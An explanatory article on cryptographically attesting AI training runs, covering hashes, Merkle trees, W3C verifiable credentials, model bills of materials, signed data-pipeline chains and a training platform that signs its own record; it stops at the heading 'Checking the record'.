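# Cryptographic Attestation of AI Training with Verifiable Credentials

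## How signed credentials describe a training run

Cryptographic attestation of AI training is the practice of issuing signed, checkable statements about which data and code a developer used to train a model, which machines ran the code, and which weights (the numbers a neural network learns) resulted. The practice borrows from software security, where publishers sign their programs, and from digital identity, where a university can sign a degree certificate that an employer's computer checks.

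A file of model weights carries little readable trace of its origin. A customer or regulator who receives one can run and test the model but cannot read off the documents it learned from, so they depend on the developer's account. Cryptography can make later changes to that account detectable, but it is harder to establish that the account was accurate in the first place.

### The stages of a run

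Training is only one of the steps in making a model. The developer first collects data by crawling web pages, buying archives or generating text with another model. Software then prepares the data by filtering it, removing duplicates, splitting the text into tokens (the word fragments a language model takes as input) and mixing the sources in chosen proportions. During training, a program reads the data in batches and adjusts the model's weights slightly after each one, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set, often to make the model follow instructions or refuse some requests. Testers then evaluate the model by measuring what it does, and the developer releases it by publishing the weights or putting them behind a paid service. Inference, in which the model answers queries, may continue for years after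 release. Users of the service may then also wonder whether it is running the same weights that the testers evaluated.

Some parts of a training run leave files that are easy to fingerprint, such as a block of text, a program, a checkpoint, or a test report. Events are harder to fingerprint. No single file can prove the claim "we ran this program on these files and got those weights," which is about what machines did, or the claim "we trained no other version," which is about everything the developer did.

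### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a one-line settings file or a terabyte of text. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma in the terabyte changes about half of the fingerprint's bits. Some files must share a fingerprint, since there are more files than fingerprints, but finding such a pair by brute force takes around $2^{128}$ attempts, which is infeasible. A developer who publishes the hash of a weights file therefore commits to that exact file, and anyone who later receives the weights can hash them and check the result against the published hash.

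Comparing hashes detects only exact matches. Two copies of a book that differ by a trailing space have unrelated hashes, so this method cannot show that a dataset contains a nearly identical copy of the book.

A plain hash also hides less than one might expect. If a developer publishes the hash of a public dataset, anyone with a copy can hash it and recognise the match. If the hidden value is a single training setting, an outsider can run through the plausible values in a moment. A commitment closes that gap with a random string. The developer picks a random 256-bit value $r$, joins it to the message $m$, and publishes

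$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means "followed by". To open the commitment, the developer reveals $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recompute $c$. Until then, guessing $m$ gets an outsider nowhere without $r$ (cryptographers call this property hiding). And the developer cannot switch to some other $m'$, because that would take an $r'$ with $H(r' \,\|\, m') = c$, which is the kind of collision nobody can find (this is binding).

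To make digital signatures, a signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Signing software combines the private key with the hash of a message to produce a short value, the signature. Checking software then uses the message, the signature and the public key to determine whether the signature is valid. A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show when they signed, whether they were honest, or whether the key had been stolen by then.

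### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets a verifier check a single record without downloading the whole training set, which may have millions of records. If the whole set were hashed into one fingerprint, the verifier would have to download all of it to check that record.

For a list of four records, the developer hashes each one to get $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$, then hashes these in pairs to get $h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2)$ and $h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4)$. Hashing the pair gives the Merkle root, $H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$, which is 32 bytes long and commits to the whole list in order. To prove that record 3 is in the list, the developer gives the verifier the record, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes the record to get $h_3$, hashes $h_3$ with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, hashes $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$, and compares the result with the published root.

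A proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so a proof for $n$ records needs $\log_2 n$ hashes. With $2^{20}$ records (1,048,576), the proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, plus 20 bits for the record's position. Sending every leaf hash instead would take 32 MiB. Doubling the dataset adds only one 32-byte hash to each proof. A proof also exposes the hash of a neighbouring record, and anyone who sees that hash can recover a short or predictable record by guessing, so a developer with private data should add a random string to every leaf.

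Because inclusion proofs are short, a verifier can spot-check records without downloading much extra data. If 1% of the committed records are of a kind the developer promised to exclude, and the verifier draws 300 positions at random, the chance of missing every bad record is about $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The 300 proofs add 192,000 bytes to the records themselves. An inclusion proof shows that a record is under the root, but not that it was used in training, since the training program may have read a different list. A plain Merkle tree also offers no short proof that a given record is absent.

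### A credential for a training run

Roots and hashes need a wrapper to tie them to a model, a date and a responsible party. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, maintains a general format for this. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, define a verifiable credential as a tamper-evident set of claims whose authorship a verifier can check cryptographically. An issuer makes the claims, a holder keeps and presents the credential, and a verifier checks it. The standard examples are degrees and driving licences. But the subject of a claim can be any thing at all, so a model will do. Here is a short training credential in the W3C format, with the long values cut:

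```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "TrainingRunCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:example:lab",
  "validFrom": "2026-03-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2028-03-01T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "urn:example:model-a",
    "weightsHash": "sha256:9f2c...",
    "datasetRoot": "sha256:41ab...",
    "datasetRecords": 1048576,
    "codeHash": "sha256:c07e...",
    "cluster": "512 accelerators, site B"
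  },
  "credentialStatus": {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "2041",
    "statusListCredential": "did:example:lab/status/3"
  },
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "cryptosuite": "eddsa-jcs-2022",
    "created": "2026-03-02T09:15:00Z",
    "verificationMethod": "did:example:lab#key-1",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
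    "proofValue": "z58D..."
  }
}
```

A real credential would open with one more compulsory line, `@context`, which lists the vocabularies that give each term its meaning.

The `issuer` field holds an address that the issuer picks to identify itself. Here it is a decentralized identifier (DID), which resolves to a document listing the public keys its controller uses. The word between the two colons names the lookup method. Depending on the method, the document may be on a website or a ledger, and with `did:key` the identifier encodes the public key. DIDs are optional. Sporny and colleagues accept any URL and recommend one that leads to a document with the issuer's keys. Either way, the identifier establishes only control of a key. `did:example:lab` doesn't show which company controls it, so the verifier has to learn that from another source. If the key document is on the company's website,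 an intruder there can replace the key with their own.

The optional `validFrom` and `validUntil` fields set the period in which a credential is valid. A credential with neither is valid indefinitely from its creation. The issuer writes these dates and the `created` date in the proof, so they are all claims by the issuer. In one of the specification's examples, a degree credential has a `validFrom` of January 2010 and a proof dated April 2025, which is reasonable for a degree.

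`credentialSubject` contains the claims themselves. The property names for weights, data and code are made up for this example, since the W3C data model supplies only general-purpose properties and lets others define specialised ones. Any developer can publish a vocabulary under what Sporny and colleagues call an open world assumption, meaning that any entity can make any claim about any other. A companion specification lets the issuer attach a schema, which is a template for the expected fields. A schema can reject a training credential with no `datasetRoot`, but it would still accept 32 random bytes as the value.

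The `credentialStatus` field lets a verifier check whether the issuer has revoked a credential, meaning withdrawn it before it expires. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) describes the W3C mechanism. The issuer publishes a long string of bits, one for each credential, and sets a credential's bit to revoke it. The sample above points to bit 2041 of its list. A list has 131,072 entries by default, which is 16 KB, and it compresses to a few hundred bytes when the issuer has revoked only a handful. Bundling many credentials into one list also protects privacy, because a request for the list does not reveal which credential the verifier is checking. A developer who finds that a dataset root was wrong can revoke the credential and issue a corrected one, but can also leave the bit unset to avoid drawing attention to the mistake. An unset bit therefore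 shows only that the issuer has not withdrawn the claims.

The `proof` field names the signing method and the key, and ends with the signature.

### Two ways of securing it

The sample uses an embedded proof, under a specification called Data Integrity. Bernstein and colleagues break the work into three steps. Software first transforms the credential into a canonical form, stripping out spaces and line breaks and putting the field names in a fixed order, so that two copies with different layouts come out the same. It then hashes the result. Last, it generates the proof, normally a signature. In the plain signing suites there is a twist before the signature: the software also canonicalises and hashes the proof's own details (the date, the key reference, the purpose) and signs the two hashes joined together,

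$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk,\; H(\text{proof details}) \,\|\, H(\text{credential})\big)$$

where $sk$ is the private key. Without that, someone could alter the stated date or key reference and leave the signature intact. The verifier repeats the transformation and the hashing, then checks $\sigma$ against the public key.

The alternative is an enveloping proof, which wraps the credential. The W3C specification for these proofs uses two families of internet standards, JOSE and COSE. With JOSE, software encodes a header and the credential (the payload) as text, joins them, signs the result and sends everything as one compact string. COSE does much the same in a binary format, and the result can be small enough for a QR code. Since the signature covers the encoded message as sent, the verifier doesn't have to convert the credential to a canonical form. The advantage of an embedded proof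 is that the credential stays a readable document with one extra field. The choice hardly matters for evidence about training, because both methods show who signed the credential and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether its claims are true.

Both families also have variants for selective disclosure, which let the holder hide some claims while the verifier can still check the signature on the rest. A developer can use this to prove the code hash to a customer without revealing which cluster it used, but a verifier may therefore see only part of a credential. In the Data Integrity variants, the issuer marks certain claims as mandatory, and the holder cannot hide those. However, a developer that issues and presents credentials about its own model also chooses which claims are mandatory.

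Sporny and colleagues call claims self-asserted when the issuer and the holder are the same. A verifier can detect this because the two identifiers match. Comparing identifiers won't detect a company that issues under one DID and presents under another, so a verifier who cares about independence needs to know who controls each identifier.

### What the verifier checks

For the sample credential, the checks run roughly in this order:

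1. Check the form. The compulsory fields (`@context`, `type`, `issuer`, `credentialSubject`) must be there and well-formed, and the credential must fit its schema if it has one.
2. Find the key. Resolve the address in `verificationMethod` to a public key, and confirm that the issuer's key document lists that key for making assertions.
3. Check the signature, by repeating the transformation and the hashing.
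4. Check the dates against today's date.
5. Fetch the status list, check the list's own signature, and read bit 2041.
6. Decide whether this issuer is one to believe about these particular claims.
7. Hash the weights file actually received and compare it with `weightsHash`.

Verification, in the W3C sense, ends at step 5. Step 6 is part of what Sporny and colleagues call validation, and they leave its rules to each verifier. They note that a verifier either trusts an issuer directly or does not. The data model implies no chain of delegated trust like the one behind website certificates, where a browser accepts a site because an authority vouched for it. Step 7 is easy to forget, but without it a credential that passes the earlier steps may describe a different file from the one on the verifier's disk.

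In the specification's introduction, Sporny and colleagues write, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein," and they repeat the point in the formal definition of verification. If the lab in the sample entered the root of a clean dataset but trained on a dirty one, every check in the list could still pass.

### Where the standards stand

Version 2.0 of the data model became a W3C Recommendation, W3C's term for a finished web standard, on 15 May 2025. It was one of seven related specifications that became Recommendations together, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. The seven cover everything in the sample credential, including the status list and both ways of securing the credential. Two companion documents were not included. Bernstein and colleagues explain that the schema specification still lacks two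 independent implementations, and that one of the selective-disclosure methods can't be finalized until the Internet Engineering Task Force finishes BBS, the signature scheme it uses.

W3C is revising the data model. Its announcement *First Public Working Draft* (W3C, 2026) introduced a draft of version 2.1 dated 9 April. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026), a draft from 30 July, lists several new specifications that the working group hopes will become Recommendations. Three of them are relevant to long-lived records about AI models. One defines signatures that should survive quantum computers. Another, Recognized Entities, gives verifiers a standard way to learn, for example, that an auditor is recognised to assess conformance to a particular standard, which would help with step 6 above. Under the third, Forgery Defense, issuers publish indexed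 lists of compact fingerprints of their credentials, as a second safeguard in case someone later breaks a signing key. None of the three was a finished standard at the end of July 2026.

### Anchoring

Publishing fingerprints for later comparison is an old idea, usually called anchoring in attestation systems. The developer hashes a record and puts the hash in a log or ledger that others can read and the developer cannot rewrite. To save space, the developer can gather a day's records under one Merkle root, publish the root, and keep a short inclusion proof for each record.

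Anchoring deals with a weakness that signatures leave open. A signature protects a record against everyone except the signer. The lab that holds the private key can write a new credential tomorrow, give it last year's date, and sign it, and the signature will be flawless. If last year's log holds no matching hash, the lab has nothing to back up the date. If the log does hold one, the record existed by the time of that entry. An anchor thus fixes a latest possible date of creation, as far as one trusts the log's clock and its keepers. It sets no earliest date, since the record may have been lying in a drawer for a year before anyone anchored it. (To show that a record is *not* older than some moment, its author can include a value nobody could have predicted, such as that day's newest hash from a public ledger.)

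Anchoring the dataset root before the run and each checkpoint during it makes a false account of training harder to produce, because the developer would have to prepare it in advance and keep it consistent as the run went on. If the first anchor comes after training has finished, the developer has had the whole run to invent one.

Anchoring a record's hash in a log does not show that the record is true, since the log also accepts hashes of false records, or that it is the only one. Suppose a lab prepares two credentials for the same model, one listing only licensed data and the other listing everything, and anchors both on the same day. An outsider cannot tell from the two hashes in the log that they concern the same model. Two years later, the lab can present whichever credential is more convenient, along with its genuine anchor. Detecting this requires a rule that the cryptography does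 not provide, such as a public register that allows one entry per model.

The W3C specification calls signed credentials tamper-evident, which is more accurate than tamper-proof. Anyone with write access to the disk can change a credential, but the altered copy will fail its cryptographic check. Deleting the file leaves no failed check, so a verifier can detect the deletion only by knowing from another source that the file should exist.

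### Four questions for any attestation

The same four questions apply to every kind of evidence about training: who signs, what the signer observed, what a verifier must trust, and what the record leaves out. In the sample credential, the lab signs claims about its own training run. The signing software received a finished document containing some hashes, and nothing in the credential shows that this software, or anything else with access to the key, monitored the training program as it read the data. The verifier must trust the lab's honesty and competence, its care of the private key, and whoever hosts the key document and the status list. The sample has no field for how the lab collected or filtered its data, for later fine-tuning of the hashed weights, or for a run that the lab never declared. Other kinds of evidence change these answers. A processor with protected hardware can sign a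 statement identifying the code loaded into it, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a computation without seeing its private inputs.

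## Verifiable credentials for models and for each transfer of data

If a lab signs one credential for a whole training run, it may be vouching for work that others did. Universities, archives and vendors collect much of the data, contractors filter and label it, and another company may host the finished model. Two designs divide the record so that each party can sign for its own part. The first, from 2021, attaches a signed list of ingredients to a finished model. The second, from 2026, adds a signature wherever data passes from one process to the next.

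### A bill of materials for a model

Manufacturers keep a bill of materials (BOM) for each product, listing its parts and sub-assemblies. Software publishers adopted the practice, using formats such as CycloneDX, so that when someone discovers a flaw in a code library, the makers of every product containing that library can find out quickly. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to machine-learning models, with datasets and people as the parts.

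Barclay and colleagues had in mind a practitioner, such as a doctor, who relies on a model without knowing what data went into it. Researchers may find bias or wrong labels in a dataset years after its release, and people who use models trained on it may never find out. The law can change too. Barclay and colleagues cite an account by USAID, the American aid agency, that essential services stopped after South Africa's 2013 data protection act because of doubts about whether the required data-management processes were in place. These services included the distribution of medicines for chronic conditions.

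Their prototype, the AI Scrutineer, consists of three agents, in the older sense of software that holds keys and credentials on someone's behalf. The publisher's agent signs the BOM, the model's agent holds it, and the scrutineer's agent requests and verifies it for the practitioner. The publisher's agent can shut down once it has issued the credential, but the model's agent has to stay online at a known address so that others can fetch the BOM. All three run on Hyperledger Aries, an open-source toolkit for digital identity, which uses a blockchain to protect the credential templates and the list of revoked credentials.

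### Filling the list

Barclay and colleagues attached the prototype to TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's software for running the steps of training as an automated pipeline. They started from a Google demonstration of the Model Card Toolkit, a program that drafts a model card (a page or two on what a model is for and how it behaves) from the pipeline's metadata. The process they added has four steps:

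1. The toolkit reads the model's name, overview and version number from the pipeline.
2. A person enters the other fields in a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code.
3. The notebook sends the finished BOM to the publisher's agent.
4. The agent puts the BOM inside a verifiable credential, signs it and issues it to the model's agent.

The worked example uses the UCI Census Income dataset, a public file of 1994 US census records. Students often use it to practise predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

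| Field in the BOM | Value in the example | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, overview, version | Those of Google's demonstration model | TFX pipeline |
| Model's web page | A placeholder | Typed in the notebook |
| Dataset | UCI Census Income, with the role "training" and a download link | Typed in the notebook |
| Contributors | Mary Morgan, programmer; Phil Jukes, data scientist | Typed in the notebook |
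| Agents to ask about the dataset and the people | Two addresses on a local network | Typed in the notebook |

According to a caption in the paper, the TFX pipeline populates the BOM, but the code in the same figure sets the dataset's name to a hand-typed string. If the pipeline had trained on a different file, the notebook would have sent the same name and the agent would have signed it. Barclay and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated some of the metadata about data and people. Only three descriptive fields in the credential came from the system that did the training, and none of them concerns the data.

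### Credentials for the ingredients

An entry in the BOM is more credible if it links to a statement by someone other than the model's publisher. The design therefore lets each dataset have its own agent, which holds credentials from whoever produced the data. Barclay and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious university, UniOfScience. A scientist there fills in a web form about a dataset, and software turns the answers into a credential and signs it with the university's key. Verifiers find the matching public key through `did:web`, a DID method that stores the key document on an organisation's own website.

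The sample credential for a dataset contains two claims: a hash of the dataset, which anyone with the file can check, and "Data Ethically Sourced", with the value "YES", which can't be verified from the file.

Contributors could also have agents that hold proof of their qualifications. Barclay and colleagues call this more controversial, since it would put personal information about programmers and data scientists into a record that strangers can request.

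With separate credentials for datasets, the BOM can work like a product recall. Suppose a hospital has used a model for three years when the university discovers that it mislabelled some of the data and revokes the dataset's credential. The next time someone at the hospital opens the scrutineer's page, the software follows the link from the BOM to the dataset, finds the revocation and shows a warning. The company that trained the model doesn't need to do anything, provided somebody keeps the model's agent running. This is probably the most useful property of the design, but it depends on the company having listed the dataset in the BOM.

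### What the green tick means

The practitioner scans a QR code or types in an address to open a web page that shows a small graph linking the model to its dataset and contributors. Below the graph are the model's details, short biographies of the contributors, a description of the dataset and a green tick.

The tick means that the scrutineer's agent got this information from a credential validly signed by the publisher, and that nobody has altered it since. Barclay and colleagues are clear that nobody has checked the list, though a busy doctor could easily take the tick to mean that somebody has. They assume that the practitioner "trusts the ML publisher to provide accurate information about the model", and add that the information is useful only to the extent that this trust is justified. Elsewhere they write, less carefully, that presenting a credential demonstrates to the verifier that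 its claims are true, a reading that the data model of Sporny and colleagues rules out.

The publisher both writes and signs the BOM, so the cryptography protects the practitioner against tampering by others but not against false claims by the publisher. Barclay and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this reliance on the publisher. A little-known issuer could obtain credentials from a better-known body, and inspectors or regulators could issue their own credentials certifying that a dataset or model meets some guideline. The practitioner would then rely on the inspector, and would want to know what the inspector had examined.

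The BOM template also has no field for a hash of the model or the data, which is a problem even when the publisher is honest. A publisher could put new weights behind an old name and version number, perhaps by accident, and the tick would stay green. An intruder on the download site could replace the census file, and the tick would stay green then too. The dataset's own credential may contain a hash, but only if the producer issued one.

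A later version of the W3C data model, 2.0, would close this gap. It has a `relatedResource` field for files that a credential refers to, and every entry in the field must include a digest (a hash). A compliance report by Blockcerts, a system for issuing credentials, repeats this rule. A BOM that listed its weights and datasets in this field would bind each of them to exact bytes.

The other idea is to use the hash as the name of the thing described. *Using VCs for source code provenance* (Wyman, 2026), a message to a W3C mailing list, sketches credentials for single functions in a program. Each credential identifies its function by a SHA-256 hash of the code. Wyman wanted to store each credential inside the source file it described. A hash cannot cover a text that contains the hash, so his scheme removes the credential before hashing. A developer who stored a credential in the same file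 as the weights would need a similar rule. Wyman also asked whether there was an established practice for naming subjects by their content, because the standard's examples are nearly all people and organisations.

Barclay and colleagues evaluated the AI Scrutineer by building it. They left trials with engineers, practitioners and policy makers to future work, along with the question of how to run a separate agent for every dataset and model at scale. They also note that a model's agent can use selective disclosure to control how much information each requester receives, so a customer and a regulator could see different versions of the same supply chain.

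### A signature at every handover

A BOM describes a model after it is finished. By then the data may have passed through a dozen programs at several companies, and if somebody swapped a file along the way, the BOM does not show where. In 2026, Yoshi Aoki of Inco Engineering in Czechia proposed a more detailed record called PipelinePassCredential.

The design covers a pipeline in which several organisations handle data one after another. Each process boundary, where data moves from one process to the next, has its own DID. At each boundary, the process signs a W3C credential containing a hash of the incoming data, a hash of the outgoing data, metadata about the transformation, and a link to the previous credential. The final recipient can follow these links back to check whether the data is intact, who signed at each step and which organisation each signer belongs to, without asking any of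 the organisations.

Software can compute both hashes as the files pass through, so the signing program has at least handled the bytes it describes. This is better evidence than a dataset name typed into a notebook. The metadata about the transformation is harder to verify, because somebody has to supply the description of what the program did, such as "removed duplicates".

Credentials that build on earlier credentials predate this design by some years. Hardman and Harchandani (2019) set out the concept for Hyperledger Aries in *Chained Credentials*. They had previously used the name "delegatable credentials" but changed it because delegation was only one of the uses. Hardman (2022) later stressed in a message to the W3C mailing list that the mechanism works with any credential system, including those that follow the W3C data model.

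A specification from Trust Over IP, a digital identity industry group, distinguishes a chain of authorship, which shows who wrote each piece of data, from a chain of authority, which shows who gave the author the right to write it. In PipelinePassCredential, the linked credentials for cleaning, training and other steps form a chain of authorship, and a chain of authority runs from the company that owns a process to the process itself.

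Applying such a chain to training raises two practical questions. The first is where to keep the history. Wyman argued in the mailing-list discussion that a component's full history should stay with the component, and that a program using it should record only a reference. References keep credentials short, but if a data contractor closes and its server disappears, recipients can no longer use a reference to retrieve its credential, so they would benefit from keeping copies.

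Aoki's chain is also linear, but training data rarely follows a single line of transfers. A large language model may draw on hundreds of sources, each with its own history. Its training credential would then need a list of input hashes and a link for each, which turns the chain into a tree. Trust Over IP's specification provides for trees as well as chains. The checks stay the same, but a branch can be missing in many more places.

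### Identifiers that cost almost nothing

A chain of valid signatures is worth little if the verifier doesn't know who the signers are, and anyone can make a DID. Under the W3C Credentials Community Group's specification for `did:key`, software generates a key pair and derives the identifier from the public key. No registry records the identifier and no one approves it, so an ordinary laptop can make thousands in a second.

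A lab that wanted its data to look independently cleaned could therefore quickly invent a cleaning contractor, an auditor and a data vendor, and produce valid signatures for all three. A DID method that relies on websites takes only a little more work to abuse. For their example, Barclay and colleagues registered a domain name for UniOfScience, a fictional university, and put a key document on it. The university's DID resolved just as a real one's would.

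Aoki addresses this problem by combining opt-in trust with delegation. Opt-in trust ordinarily means that a recipient trusts no identifier by default and accepts only those it has judged trustworthy. Someone who invents a thousand DIDs therefore gains nothing, because no recipient has accepted any of them.

A list of every process at every company would be unmanageable because processes come and go. Delegation lets a recipient list owners instead. Suppose a recipient decides to trust a data contractor and records the contractor's owner DID. The contractor uses its owner key to sign a statement that a certain process DID may sign on its behalf. When a credential arrives from that process, the recipient checks the process's signature on the credential, then the owner's signature on the statement, and then that the owner is on its list. The recipient's decision to trust the contractor therefore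 covers every process that the contractor has authorised.

This arrangement also limits the damage from a stolen key. The contractor can keep its owner key offline and use it only to authorise processes. If an intruder copies a process key from a busy server, the contractor withdraws that authorisation and issues another, and recipients need not change their lists. With a bare `did:key`, however, the controller cannot replace or deactivate the key, so the Community Group strongly discourages using one for interactions that last weeks or months. Records about AI models may need to last for years. Some DID methods have delegation built in. Fotiou, Polyzos and Siris (2025) describe `did:self`, which allows controlled delegation without a trusted registry.

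Delegation doesn't prove which program signed a credential, because a process DID identifies only a key, and the owner can give that key to any program or to an employee who writes credentials by hand. The recipient also still has to match the owner's DID to a company, and official business registers can help with this. UNTP's *Verifiable Credentials*, part of the United Nations Transparency Protocol for supply chains, notes that DIDs differ from the identifiers that official agencies maintain, but that issuers can link the two. Inventing a contractor whose DID leads to an entry in a national company register is much harder than generating a key pair, although someone could still register a shell company.

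In another paper, Aoki describes three stages of trust in data, derived from a study of 20 industries: implicit trust, then regulatory attestation, then cryptographic provenance. Opt-in trust suggests that regulators will still have a role, although the order of the stages suggests that cryptography replaces them. Somebody must decide which owners to accept, and for most recipients the easiest basis for that decision is a licence or an audit.

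### What the security analysis covers

Aoki analyses the design against a Dolev-Yao attacker, a standard model for studying protocols. This attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, alter, replay and inject messages, but cannot forge a signature or find two files with the same hash. Aoki also verifies that the design covers the threats in STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

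These are sensible tools for checking whether outsiders can corrupt the chain, but they help little with dishonest insiders. A contractor who signs a false description with its own key has broken no cryptography and altered no message, and none of the six STRIDE categories covers an authorised signer who lies. Aoki acknowledges that the design attests to who signed the data and how the chain fits together, but not that the signed content is truthful.

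Aoki also compares eight existing approaches to provenance along five axes, and rates PipelinePassCredential on an extended set of seven. These ratings describe the designs' features on paper. Nobody has measured the speed of the complete PipelinePassCredential system, and Aoki lists empirical validation as an open challenge.

Making a signature takes a small fraction of a millisecond whatever the size of the dataset, but hashing time grows in proportion to the data. At one gigabyte per second, a plausible speed for SHA-256 on one modern processor core, hashing a 10-terabyte dataset takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The sender does this once, and a careful receiver does it again. Splitting the data into blocks under a Merkle root lets many cores share the work, so hashing would probably not stop a large lab from using such a chain. The overhead of looking up DIDs, fetching delegations and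 checking revocations across many companies is harder to estimate.

### A chain of three credentials

A hypothetical chain shows which errors the checks catch. A data contractor cleans a web crawl, a lab trains a model on the result, and a hosting company packages the weights for download. Each signs one credential, and each link is a hash of the previous credential. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

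| | Cleaning | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Contractor | Lab | Hosting company |
| Input hash | `3b1e` (raw crawl) | `a70c` (cleaned text) | `5d92` (weights) |
| Output hash | `a70c` (cleaned text) | `5d92` (weights) | `e418` (package) |
| Link to previous credential | None | `90fd` | `27b6` |
| Description | Removed duplicates and all medical records | Trained on the cleaned text | Compressed the weights |

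An auditor receives the three credentials, the cleaned text and the download package, and makes five checks:

- **Signature:** each credential's signature matches the key of the process that issued it.
- **Authority:** an owner on the auditor's list has authorised each process.
- **Link:** the hash of each credential equals the link in the next one.
- **Handover:** each stage's output hash equals the next stage's input hash.
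- **File:** each file that the auditor holds has the output hash recorded for it.

Suppose that, after all three companies have signed, someone with access to the contractor's storage adds a thousand advertisements to the cleaned text. The auditor hashes the file and gets `c3f5`, but the cleaning credential lists `a70c`, so the file check fails. The contractor's signature remains valid because it covers the credential, which nobody has changed.

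The intruder might try to repair this by changing `a70c` to `c3f5` in the cleaning credential. The file check then passes, but the signature check fails. If the contractor itself made the change, it can sign a fresh credential with the new hash, so the signature check passes too. But the lab's credential still has the old link, `90fd`, and the old input hash, `a70c`, so the link and handover checks both fail. To hide the change completely, the contractor would need the lab and the hosting company to sign again.

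This protection comes from having several independent signers. If one company owned all three stages, it could quickly reissue the whole chain, and only an anchored hash or an old copy held by someone else would reveal the change.

The checks also depend on someone hashing the actual file at the right time. Suppose the intruder altered the text before training. If the lab's software hashes the file on arrival, it finds the mismatch with `a70c` at once and the lab can stop. If the software instead copies `a70c` from the contractor's credential to save three hours, the lab trains on the altered text and signs a wrong input hash. An auditor who later gets a clean copy of the text from the contractor will see all five checks pass.

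In the last case, nobody alters anything. The contractor's filter for medical records crashes on one folder, leaving 40,000 patient letters in the cleaned text. An employee notices but decides the deadline matters more, and signs the usual description: "Removed duplicates and all medical records." The cleaned text, including the letters, has the hash `a70c`. The lab receives exactly this file, hashes it, gets the same hash and trains on it.

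| Check | File altered after signing | Intruder also edits the credential | Contractor alters the file and signs again | False description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Authority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Link | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass |
| Handover | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass |
| File | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass |

All five checks pass despite the false description because none of them compares the description with the file. The hash matches the file, which contains patient letters. The signature shows that the contractor's process signed both the hash and the description, but the signature check processes the description as a string of characters and does not test whether it is true.

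The chain still has some value to someone who later finds the letters. The credential names the contractor, identifies the exact file and records the promise, and the contractor will struggle to deny having signed it unless it can argue that someone stole the key. If the filter program gives the same result every time, someone with the raw crawl and a working copy of the filter could also rerun the cleaning and check whether the output hashes to `a70c`, but a customer with only the download package could not.

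Issuers could at least state how they know what they claim. Wyman's proposal for source code includes a scale for this, from functions tested against a published specification down to code that a language model wrote with no traceable basis. A data-cleaning contractor could likewise state whether its description comes from a filter's log or from an employee's account. This would tell a verifier more only if the contractor is honest, because a dishonest one would choose the better label.

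Having an outsider issue the credential helps only to the extent that the outsider checks what it certifies. *AgentDID* (2026) describes a scheme for identifying AI agents in which separate issuers verify an agent's claims before signing them. The provenance attributes include the base model and the sources of its training data. To confirm provenance, an issuer asks the controller, the party that runs the agent, for a signed statement proving its relationship to the agent. This statement is good evidence of who controls the agent, but an issuer would still have to examine the data or the training run to find out what the base model learned from.

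## A training platform that signs its own record

An issuer that runs the training itself does not have to rely on the developer's account of it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such an issuer, a shared training platform built at Ghent University. The developer uploads a dataset and a model, and the platform trains the model and signs a bill of materials for the result.

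Other tools write this document after training. ALOHA, an earlier program, compiles bills of materials for models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. It relies on the metadata uploaded with each model, so it misses any dataset the uploader left out.

### From a job to a signed record

A developer submits a job through the platform's web interface, giving a dataset, a model file and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The platform accepts only TensorFlow models that do classification or regression on tables or images, and it runs only its own training program. Developers cannot supply a script. Vandendriessche and colleagues treat this restriction as essential, because a developer who could run code on the training machine could also use it to falsify the record. The job then goes through six steps:

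1. A scheduler hands the job to a worker, a program that runs it inside a container (an isolated software environment).
2. The worker downloads the dataset, the model and the settings.
3. It trains the model, noting the framework, the batch size, the container image and the use of computing resources.
4. It hashes the input and output files with SHA-256, lists the hashes in an in-toto link file, and signs that file.
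5. It writes the bill of materials in CycloneDX format, with a reference to the link file, and signs that as well.
6. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

In-toto is an open framework for recording the steps in making a piece of software. A link file covers one step. It lists the files that went in as `materials` and the files that came out as `products`. The core of a link for a small training job might look like this, with invented hashes:

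```
{
  "_type": "link",
  "name": "training",
  "materials": {
    "dataset.zip": {"sha256": "71c4..."},
    "model.keras": {"sha256": "08ee..."}
  },
  "products": {
    "trained_model.keras": {"sha256": "d35a..."},
    "metrics.json": {"sha256": "4b90..."}
  }
}
```

A separate in-toto document, the layout, sets out which steps should happen and which keys may sign for each.

The CycloneDX file describes the dataset, the model and the software environment, and summarises the known security flaws that a scanner found in the workers' container images. SPDX, a rival format, has had fields for AI since version 3.0, but *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that tools for generating such inventories automatically are still scarce, and presents a new one. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes another generator, kBs-aibom, which marks each attribute as declared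 by a person, inferred by the software, or unresolved.

### Checking the record

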